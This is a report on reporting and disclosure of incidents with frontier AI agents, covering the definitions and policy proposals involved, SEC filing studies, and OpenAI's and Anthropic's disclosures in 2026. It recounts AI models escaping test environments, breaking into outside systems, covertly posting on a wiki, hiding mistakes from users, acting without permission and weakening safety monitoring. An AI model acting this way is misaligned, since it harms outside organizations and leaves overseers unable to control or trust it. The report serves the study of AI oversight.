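The day after the meeting, three agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). As recently as July 2025, Wei and Heim had found no agreed definition of an AI incident. The agencies supplied two definitions of their own:

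- A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the policies, controls or security measures that limit its task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
- A *control near miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

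An event doesn't count as a control incident if an attacker directs the agent's actions, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The table shows how the different rules apply to a model that submits a form without permission.

| Event | State laws | EU | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model submits the form and does no damage | No report | Probably no report | Control incident |
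| A filter blocks the attempt | No report | No report | Probably a near miss |
| An attacker's hidden instructions make the model submit it | No report | Probably no report | Not a control incident |
| The model also deceives the developer to disable its monitoring | Report if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Report if it leads to serious harm or a security breach | Control incident |

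The federal definition covers the failures that other developers could learn the most from, but reporting them is voluntary. The exception for attackers may tempt a developer to blame hidden instructions when the cause is unclear. To counter this, the agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, analyze the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

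Congress could make some of this compulsory. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that combines incident reporting, independent audits and emergency powers. It would override state law in three specific areas, less broadly than an earlier bill. As of early December 2026, it is not law. The three states have prepared for a federal law by letting developers meet the state reporting duty through an equivalent federal one. Illinois accepts a federal system only if it also includes outside audits.

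### An exchange that borrows from aviation

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), mainly for AI security incidents. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot, compares it with NASA's aviation reporting system, which he once used himself. Like NASA's system, SAFE would let companies describe failures confidentially, without each report leading to a lawsuit, an enforcement case or a public relations crisis.

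SAFE would lack several things that make NASA's system work. NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in the reports, whereas the participating organizations would run SAFE, with governments as observers. NASA also publishes lessons for every pilot, while SAFE might eventually publish some of its findings. Accascina worries that members could withhold others to protect their reputations and claim that they did so for safety.

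The largest gap is immunity, because a private exchange can't waive a government's fine or an injured person's claim. A pilot who reports to NASA can escape a suspension because the regulator agreed to it. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, pointed out this gap in a comment on the article. He added that air traffic controllers can often see a pilot's mistake without a report, while an AI oversight body may not learn of a developer's mistake unless the developer reports it. Accascina accepted the point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

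In return for reporting, developers would therefore mainly get information about other members' failures. This conflicts with Accascina's proposal to keep reports confidential but make the lessons public by default. Public lessons would protect more people, but a developer could read them without contributing anything. NASA can publish its lessons and still give pilots a reason to report, because it rewards them with immunity.

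One way around this is to give contributors the information first. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary reporting hub, probably at NIST, which sets standards but doesn't enforce them. Companies that let others see a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to the data, though the public would still see some of it. They estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. One weakness, which pilots would recognize, is that the hub's staff could pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Croxton and colleagues say only that the hub should take steps to minimize retribution.

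The leading developers already have a narrower agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the participants, who include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, attempts to access or manipulate models without authorization, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how they use the agreement in practice.

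### The argument over a safe harbor

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need these details to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove negligence. Without protection, a company's lawyers have good reason to keep the report short and vague, even if the law requires the company to file one.

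The state laws already impose no penalty for reporting an incident on time, so a safe harbor would make little difference unless it covered lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues therefore proposed that governments protect developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

The main objection is that this could excuse negligence by some of the world's richest companies. A developer might release a model it had barely tested, promptly report any damage to other people's systems, and owe nothing, leaving the victims to bear the loss. Flores doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept such an offer, particularly after the mid-2026 disclosures about models escaping their test environments. Aviation's immunity protects pilots who could lose their livelihoods over an honest mistake, and it is harder to sympathize with a company that can afford to pay.

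Leniency could also make developers less careful, as it did the students in Murphy and Stranlund's experiment.

Supporters can answer by attaching conditions to the protection. A developer might qualify only if it reported within days, kept its logs, cooperated with investigators and fixed the problem. A company that reported quickly but changed nothing would lose its protection. This approach fits GovAI's other recommendations, which include independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, plans to fix failures and follow-up to make sure developers carry them out.

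Lawmakers could also exclude recklessness, crimes and deliberate concealment from the safe harbor. Each exclusion makes the protection fairer but less reliable for a developer that has to decide quickly whether to report. For example, the developer may not know on the first day whether a court will call its testing careless or reckless. Copying EPA's exclusions for serious harm and repeat violations would leave many AI incidents unprotected.

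One compromise would be to waive fines and punitive damages but still make the developer pay for the damage its model did, much as EPA's policy makes a polluter give up what it saved by breaking the rules. Victims could still recover their costs, and the developer would still have a financial reason to prevent harm. The offer would be too small to persuade a developer that mainly fears paying compensation.

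Immunity could instead apply only to near misses, where nobody has been harmed and so nobody loses a claim. But current laws rarely punish near misses, and developers may worry more about a later lawsuit. If a developer reports in March that a filter stopped a model from deleting a customer's files, and the filter fails in June, the March report would help the customer prove that the company knew of the danger. Keeping the report out of court would make it easier for a company that had ignored its own warning to escape liability, but allowing it as evidence would give companies less reason to write such reports. The law could address both problems by protecting the report only if the company had made a reasonable attempt to fix the danger, though a court would have to decide what was reasonable.

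Kolt and colleagues also suggest an incentive that doesn't excuse anyone. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. For the developer that would pay $3.1 million to report an incident and $4 million if someone exposed it, a 20 percent chance of exposure means silence costs only $0.8 million on average. If it also stood to lose a $30 million deposit, silence would cost $6.8 million on average, and it would report. Once the scheme had returned all but $5 million, silence would cost $1.8 million, which is again less than reporting, so the scheme would need to hold back a large final payment. It would also have to give developers a reason to join.

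## How rarely AI developers report, and the reasons insiders give

Most AI reporting laws are too new to have produced much of a record, but US securities law is older. It requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Researchers can compare companies' SEC filings with public lists of AI failures to see how much the companies disclose.

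### AI incidents in company filings

*Whose Risks Count?*, a study from November 2026, combined three public databases into a list of 9,001 harmful incidents. The researchers also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used an AI system involved in at least one incident. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after, so the researchers could check whether it had ever warned investors about that type of risk.

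Researchers sorted incidents and companies' warnings to investors into 24 types of risk and looked for matches. In November 2024, for instance, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first type of harm and did so again afterward, but never mentioned the second.

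| When the company's filings mentioned the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Even a general statement of risk could count as a match. Microsoft's remark that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about a Bing chatbot that made things up. The researchers checked 94 of the matched incidents and found that nearly half of the matches relied on general statements like this one. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7 percent.

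The language model Claude Opus 5.5 labeled every incident and every relevant passage, a smaller Claude model repeated part of the work, and a person labeled 100 incidents and 100 passages as a check. Agreement between the person and Opus 5.5 was 0.92 on incidents and 0.89 on passages, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are good, although a sample of 100 could miss errors in the rarer types of risk.

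Companies were far more open about some harms than others. They disclosed the type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. The gap also appears within single companies, so it doesn't just reflect which companies cause which harms.

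The study's explanation is that someone hurt by a faulty product can sue or stop buying it, whereas disinformation affects the public at large and rarely gives anyone a claim. This is plausible, but the researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what each incident cost the company. If the explanation is right, companies will also tend not to disclose AI incidents that harm strangers who don't know whom to blame.

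The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies began warning about a new type of risk 972 times, but only 6 percent of these warnings followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous 12 months, so the drop doesn't mean that companies became more candid about their own failures. Most of the new warnings came after the release of ChatGPT, when AI risks were getting much more attention in general.

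The 1.7 percent figure also doesn't measure how often frontier developers report incidents. The sample includes carmakers and retailers that use AI, and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 percent of the matched incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they were private companies during the period studied. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The companies in the sample may have discussed some of their incidents in blog posts or told a regulator about them.

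### Silence about incidents that are already public

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents to 21 listed companies and searched each company's filings for mentions of them in the 12 months after each incident. The filings identified four of the incidents and mentioned a lawsuit or investigation arising from another three. For 278 others, the companies wrote only in general terms about the technology or the harm, and this language fit both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases.

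The seven cases mostly involved money or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow took charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors recorded a $478 million adjustment for restructuring its self-driving car unit, Cruise. None of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error led to a specific disclosure. To check their search method, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures they had missed.

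The two studies agree closely, but both use the AI Incident Database, so they are not independent. Chincholikar and Chawla don't conclude that any company broke the law, since one chatbot's error may be trivial to an investor in a company as large as Alphabet.

Most of these incidents had already appeared in the press, so companies can't have left them out to keep them secret. They probably saw no duty to repeat them and nothing to gain from it. US law may also discourage disclosure. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened may be misleading investors, and the SEC has settled such charges with Facebook and others. A company's lawyers may therefore think it safer to leave a subject out than to discuss it partially.

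In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues propose adding an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, which companies use to report major events between their regular filings. The form already has an item for serious cyberattacks. They would also reverse the rule changes that let large private companies avoid public reporting. Their proposal would cover more frontier developers, but only for incidents that matter to investors, so it would leave out most near misses.

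### Share prices after AI incidents

Share prices give some idea of what an incident costs a company. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures lowered the companies' value. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average short-term loss of 21 percent, but they studied only five US firms, so one very bad case could account for much of the average. We shouldn't expect anything like that loss at a company such as Microsoft.

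*Whose Risks Count?* cites research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the relevant risk. Disclosure may make investors less surprised, which would give companies a reason to publish broad warnings. But investors in the companies that warn may already have expected trouble for other reasons. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents, and its investors could also have read about crashes in the news.

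Publishing a warning in advance differs from reporting an incident, and these studies don't show whether a company does better by announcing an incident itself. Block (2025) found in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* that share prices fell on average after companies disclosed serious cyberattacks between 2023 and 2025, and that smaller companies tended to fare worse. A manager can infer that disclosure is likely to lower the share price, but not whether exposure by someone else would lower it more. The earlier comparison of disclosed and withheld cyberattacks is still the closest evidence on that question.

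### Tens of thousands of events under review

The databases leave out incidents that never became public. These may include many of the tens of thousands of events that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, described the events as cases where models did something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping test environments or hijacking websites.

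This total comes from unnamed sources and mixes incidents with near misses and with test results that are neither. It covers internal tests as well as real use, and in some of those tests the companies deliberately tried to make their models misbehave. It also includes failed attempts, and most of the events are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. Comparing the total with the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed ten days earlier therefore doesn't show that the companies disclose almost nothing.

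The companies also run so many tests that the number of incidents can easily become large. Anthropic published an experiment in which its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape the test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, which would mean 15,000 attempts in a million runs. The task was impossible to complete without escaping, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

Publishing a rate like this is also a form of disclosure. Other developers can learn from it how often to expect a problem under given conditions, but it doesn't show what happened in any particular case, so it is of little use to a website owner whose site a model has altered.

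The backlog may delay reports. If each event took an hour to review, 20,000 events would take ten people about a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's review had gone more slowly than it wanted. Some events may therefore be unpublished because nobody has examined them properly yet, rather than because the company has decided to hide them.

### Records that could be used in court

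Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he writes that this hasn't happened as he hoped, and he puts much of the blame on liability. To win damages, a person generally has to show that they suffered harm. An incident record by definition describes harm, and the best records also explain what caused it.

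Suppose an engineer writes an honest account of how an agent deleted a customer's files, and mentions a warning the team overlooked. If the customer sues, the account could become evidence of carelessness. The company could have avoided that risk by never asking for the account. McGregor thinks the danger is growing because courts increasingly treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome.

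He has noticed that many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. Engineers can use these to fix problems, but they may not record who was harmed, which makes incidents hard to count later. The different name also gives companies only limited protection, because a court can order them to hand over bug reports too, although a report that doesn't mention harm is less useful to the person suing.

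McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. For example, the lawyers might read the full, candid account of an incident and give the engineers a rule that an agent must ask before deleting files. The engineers could then prevent the next incident without that account circulating through the company. McGregor is working with the organization Arcadia Impact on how to design such a process.

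The lawyers may withhold too much, as some have after cyberattacks. Engineers who receive a rule without learning about the incident behind it may also apply it badly or drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Even if the process works well, it mainly improves self-auditing, and the affected customer and other developers may still hear nothing.

McGregor bases his explanation on many conversations with researchers, companies and governments, but he offers no data on how often fear of lawsuits stops a report. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about exploitable flaws and dangerous capabilities rather than accounts of people they have harmed. This is circumstantial evidence that they worry about liability, but they may also find security information more useful, since an attacker who discovers a flaw in one model can try it on the others.

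### What company policies promise staff

There appears to be no published survey or interview study of frontier developers' staff on whether they report incidents and whether they expect blame or retaliation if they do. Such a study could show whether lawyers, managers or employees' own fears stop reports. The best substitute is the companies' statements about their whistleblowing policies, which cover employees who raise concerns about wrongdoing or danger.

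In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies about these policies. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. The table shows some of the answers from four other companies.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Does it cover safety concerns that break no specific policy? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover misleading outsiders about AI capabilities? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
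| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, but the policy specifies no safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards |
| Does it protect reports to outsiders if internal channels fail? | Broadly | Only to a regulator | Broadly | Broadly |
| Does it set penalties for retaliation? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All four said that they protect people who report in good faith, even if they aren't certain, and that the staff who handle complaints can investigate senior managers without approval. These protections are useful to an engineer who has seen something odd in a log and isn't sure it breaks a rule.

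The four companies promise less about what happens after someone raises a concern. None said that its policy sets out specific remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement, for someone who suffers retaliation. The published results include three companies' answers on deadlines, and two of those companies said their policies set no time limits for acknowledging or resolving a concern. "Broad" protection for outside reports may also be narrower than it sounds. OpenAI said its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law, so an engineer who went to a journalist might not have the same protection.

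Contracts can also discourage public disclosure. In two of three answers about confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, respondents acknowledged clauses that could limit what staff say publicly about safety, though not what they tell regulators or colleagues.

The companies' descriptions of their own policies don't show whether staff trust them. American railroad workers doubted similar promises until they had seen colleagues report without punishment. Researchers could test this at AI companies by anonymously surveying staff about the last incident they noticed, whom they told and what happened next. This would work better than asking whether they feel free to speak, since people who have never tried to report anything may not know.

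### Reasons that have little to do with lawsuits

Fear of lawsuits can't explain why developers don't report incidents that nobody noticed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged missing or failing to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic said their staff initially didn't notice when models tried to break out.

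Finding such incidents takes a lot of work. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered three intrusions after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The company later scanned 481 million transcripts and selected 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for closer review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company still took until August to find an incident from January, and almost no other developer could have searched on that scale.

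This is strong evidence that many incidents go unreported for a time because nobody knows about them. It doesn't rule out McGregor's explanation, because a company worried about lawsuits may choose not to look for incidents. But the delays could equally come from haste, or from a mistaken belief that the test environments were secure.

Staff may also notice an event without regarding it as an incident, partly because definitions differ on whether near misses count. A developer whose filters blocked 5,000 dangerous actions could truthfully report no incidents under a definition based on harm and thousands under one that includes near misses. Hospital staff often didn't recognize even harm that had already occurred as something to report.

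The effects of these obstacles compound. Suppose a developer's systems cause 1,000 incidents. If staff notice 20 percent of them and recognize half of those as incidents, and the company discloses 10 percent of the ones recognized, the public hears of ten. If legal protection raised the disclosure rate to 50 percent, the public would hear of 50, but 900 would still be unnoticed or unrecognized inside the company. Better monitoring that doubled the share noticed would raise the number disclosed to only 20 without legal protection, but to 100 with it.

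A company may also stay silent because a report would bring it no benefit. The filings support this explanation best, since companies rarely described even incidents that were already in the news. Several of the few incidents they did identify appeared because of a lawsuit or investigation. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company a reason not to write an incident down, but once a large enough case begins, securities law can require the company to tell its investors about it. Protecting developers from lawsuits might therefore lead them to keep better internal records, but it would also remove one of the few things that now make them disclose incidents publicly.

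## What prompted AI developers to disclose incidents

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents, mostly in blog posts that US law did not require. Their accounts and outside reporting provide enough dates to compare each company's actions with its possible motives. A developer might disclose an incident because it expects someone else to expose it, because a rival has just disclosed one, or because the law requires it. It might be preparing to sell shares, or hope to influence new rules or win support for slowing AI development. Its managers might also believe that openness makes AI safer.

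Dates in the table are in 2026 unless marked otherwise. The last column counts from when the developer learned of the incident, which was sometimes months after it happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who noticed first | When the developer made it public | Days from knowing to publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | From July 10 | July 20 | Hugging Face | July 21 | 1 |
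| OpenAI: German wiki | May 24 to June 22 | Probably June 21 | A wiki moderator | September 5 | About 76 |
| OpenAI: six further cases | From October 2025 | May 25, July 9 and August 9 (five of the six) | OpenAI | September 16 | 38 to 114 |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | By September | Apparently OpenAI | September or later | Unclear |
| Anthropic: three intrusions | From April | July 24 | Anthropic | July 30 | 6 |
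| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | August | Anthropic | September 9 | At most 39 |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Late September | Anthropic | October | Under six weeks |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | By October | Anthropic | October | Unclear |

### A breach the victim had already announced

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face contacted the police before it found out.

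On July 19, a security alert at OpenAI led staff to models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff linked them to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was sharing early findings so that defenders could understand what had happened and what the newest models can do.

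The delay is longer if counted from the first warning signs. In late May, about eight weeks before the announcement, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. When the models' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it didn't know about the message board, and testing resumed after a few days of repairs. In this case, communication within the company failed well before anyone had to decide whether to tell outsiders.

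The announcement gave few technical details. Within days, AI executives were publicly demanding more, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* adds that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defense. OpenAI published its report on August 26. The pressure may have affected how much the report contained, but it can't explain why OpenAI published one, because the company had already said on July 21 that it would share more after finishing its investigation.

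On July 28, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on other services during the same incident, and into a few more during other tests. It didn't name the services but said it was notifying their owners directly.

Some people thought the July 21 announcement served OpenAI's interests. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, who felt that the announcement blamed the model instead of the experiment and made the technology sound like science fiction. The AI newsletter thezvi says that OpenAI kept a candid report about another misaligned internal model off its official account because it feared people would see the report as hype.

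### The wiki that OpenAI didn't mention

OpenAI's agents had also spent about a month posting on the German software wiki. SiliconANGLE dates their first post to May 24. A moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them. On June 21 someone on OpenAI's own network visited the site, browsing the way a person would, and the posts stopped the next day. So somebody at the company probably knew by then, but OpenAI didn't publicly acknowledge the episode until September 5, a day after independent researchers published a report on it.

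*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Reuters story in which unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the employees' accusation was about executives.

Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but wouldn't say when the report arrived. If it arrived before the researchers published theirs, OpenAI had told a regulator that could fine it but had not told the public.

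OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and written about it in research publications, such as the documents that accompany new models. The Hugging Face breach had damaged two companies' security, so it went through the usual process for security incidents. The agents hadn't broken into the wiki, because anyone could edit its pages.

This explanation plausibly accounts for which team handled the matter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* also reports that the company at first understood even the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security issue. But by late July OpenAI knew that messages between agents had contributed to a serious breach, and the explanation doesn't account for why the wiki, where other agents had done much the same thing in public, still seemed like material for a later research publication.

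OpenAI said in its July 28 update that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face breach, and that its models had used various public websites without compromising them. Both statements may have been accurate, but readers could not have learned about the wiki from them.

The Australian government also heard about an incident late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the magazine Information Age reported in November that the government wasn't told until September. The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but condemned the incident. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, the way it classified misalignment doesn't explain the delay, because breaking into a government portal is a security incident by almost any definition. If it found the breach in September while going through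 old records, the delay came from not checking those records sooner.

### Anthropic's search after OpenAI's announcement

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. It began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. On July 27 it notified the company that had built the tests and tried to contact the three organizations. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on July 30 and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

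In its account, Anthropic also compared itself favorably with OpenAI. It pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment, whereas its own had used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation, and the newest of the three had stopped once it identified its target as real. For these reasons, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. A developer that discloses second can choose how to compare itself with the first, and Anthropic's comparison made its own failures look milder.

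In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. After studying the records more closely, it concluded that the models had played down strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly, which it now called misalignment. It said it had been in a hurry to disclose and shouldn't have made such strong claims in July. An early report can therefore be wrong about the cause, and it is likely to favor the company, which is the only party with the records.

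The September account also disclosed the January intrusion that Anthropic's first search had missed. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, which was about to investigate. Because METR could read those records, Anthropic couldn't count on keeping either the fourth incident or its mistaken explanation to itself, though it may well have disclosed both anyway.

Anthropic did not have to decide whether to disclose another Claude incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported the incident on August 4, after a model took unauthorized actions online during the institute's tests.

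In October the public also learned of the false police tip and of the visa applications, which Anthropic itself had reported to the government. Most of the delay in disclosing the tip came before Anthropic knew about it.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On September 16, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki episode, OpenAI published reports on six more cases of misalignment, along with a procedure for handling such cases. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the procedure as a way to track, investigate and disclose them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it often waited until it had several cases or was releasing a new model.

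Any employee can now flag a case and ask OpenAI to consider making it public. Technical staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether the case warrants disclosure and which facts they can share. Outlook India's *You Are Freed* adds that they also check whether any outsider needs a private warning before publication. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

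- Cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation, which have no fixed timetable.

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident but has been overruled can take it to senior leadership. This gives staff an alternative to calling a journalist, as some apparently did over the wiki. It doesn't help much if senior leaders are the ones who want to keep the incident quiet.

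The targets are much faster than OpenAI's earlier practice. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered the most recent case on August 9, 38 days before it published its report, and several others on May 25, 114 days before. If OpenAI had begun a minor investigation on July 9, when it discovered a case of models hiding mistakes from users, the report would have been due on July 27, seven weeks before it appeared.

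The targets wouldn't have shortened the longest delay, though. In October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet without asking the user, so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI didn't discover this until May 2026. The targets only cover the time after an employee flags a case, so they don't limit how long it takes to discover an incident or how long an employee hesitates before flagging it.

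The incidents that matter most to outsiders also fall outside the two fast tracks. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track, which is meant mainly for complex cases involving third parties. The wiki and Medicare portal incidents would probably have gone there too. There are good reasons for this. If a model has discovered a flaw in widely used software, announcing it before the maker has fixed it would help attackers. OpenAI says it will try to publish an initial notice early, but it sets no deadline. A company that wanted to delay disclosing an embarrassing case could cite the same reasons.

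OpenAI has continued to publish reports, which covered 19 cases by October 16. Most of the cases were from May or June, so the company was still largely working through a backlog. On October 20, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation for them.

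### Meta, Google and Alibaba

Other developers have disclosed less, or at least less systematically. Meta confirmed in August, and Google in September, that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened. These cases came after OpenAI's July announcement, which is consistent with one disclosure leading to others, but also with journalists and customers beginning to ask every developer the same question.

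An earlier case from China doesn't fit either idea. Around the start of 2026, researchers connected to Alibaba published a technical paper about an agent called ROME. It described how a firewall had alerted staff that the agent, while still in training, was making unauthorized outside connections and using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. No rival had recently disclosed anything similar, and the activity had taken place on the company's own machines. The researchers seem to have included the incident because it was an interesting result, which fits the habit OpenAI described of treating misalignment as research.

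### What Cruise left out

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, faced consequences in 2023 for giving an incomplete account of a crash. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. They played a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging, which some officials may not have seen because of a poor internet connection. Cruise also left it out of a report to the federal road safety regulator. On October 24 California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits to run driverless cars, and the chief executive resigned the following month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the road safety regulator $1.5 million, as well as a $500,000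 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate attributed the omission largely to poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. Managers had also focused on correcting news reports that blamed the taxi for the initial collision.

Cruise was legally required to report the crash, dozens of its staff knew the facts, and there was a video, so anything it withheld would probably be discovered. The economists' models imply that Cruise should have disclosed everything at once. It didn't, so managers under pressure evidently don't always weigh the chance of being caught.

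The penalties also depended on powers that nobody has over AI models in the United States. California could take Cruise's cars off the road because they needed permits, but OpenAI needed no permit to train the models that posted on the wiki. After 76 days of silence, OpenAI faced mainly bad publicity and angry legislators.

### Testing the explanations against the dates

OpenAI handled both the Hugging Face breach and the wiki in the same summer, which makes them the most informative comparison. It disclosed the breach within a day of understanding it, but took about 76 days to disclose the wiki. Its beliefs about safety, its plans to sell shares and its hopes for regulation can't have changed much between June 21 and July 21, so none of these alone can explain the difference.

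Fear of exposure can explain the timing of OpenAI's disclosures. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was looking for the culprit, and economic theory predicts a quick confession in that situation. The wiki had been nearly dormant for a decade, and OpenAI confirmed that episode only after someone else had published it. But the breach was also far more serious than the wiki episode, and Hugging Face needed OpenAI's help to find out what the models had done. A company that disclosed serious incidents on principle and ignored minor ones would have disclosed these two at the same times.

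Anthropic's July disclosure makes these motives easier to tell apart. The two organizations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, and the oldest of the three incidents had gone undetected since April. Nobody was about to expose Anthropic, yet it published within six days. A developer that cared only about getting caught would probably have waited.

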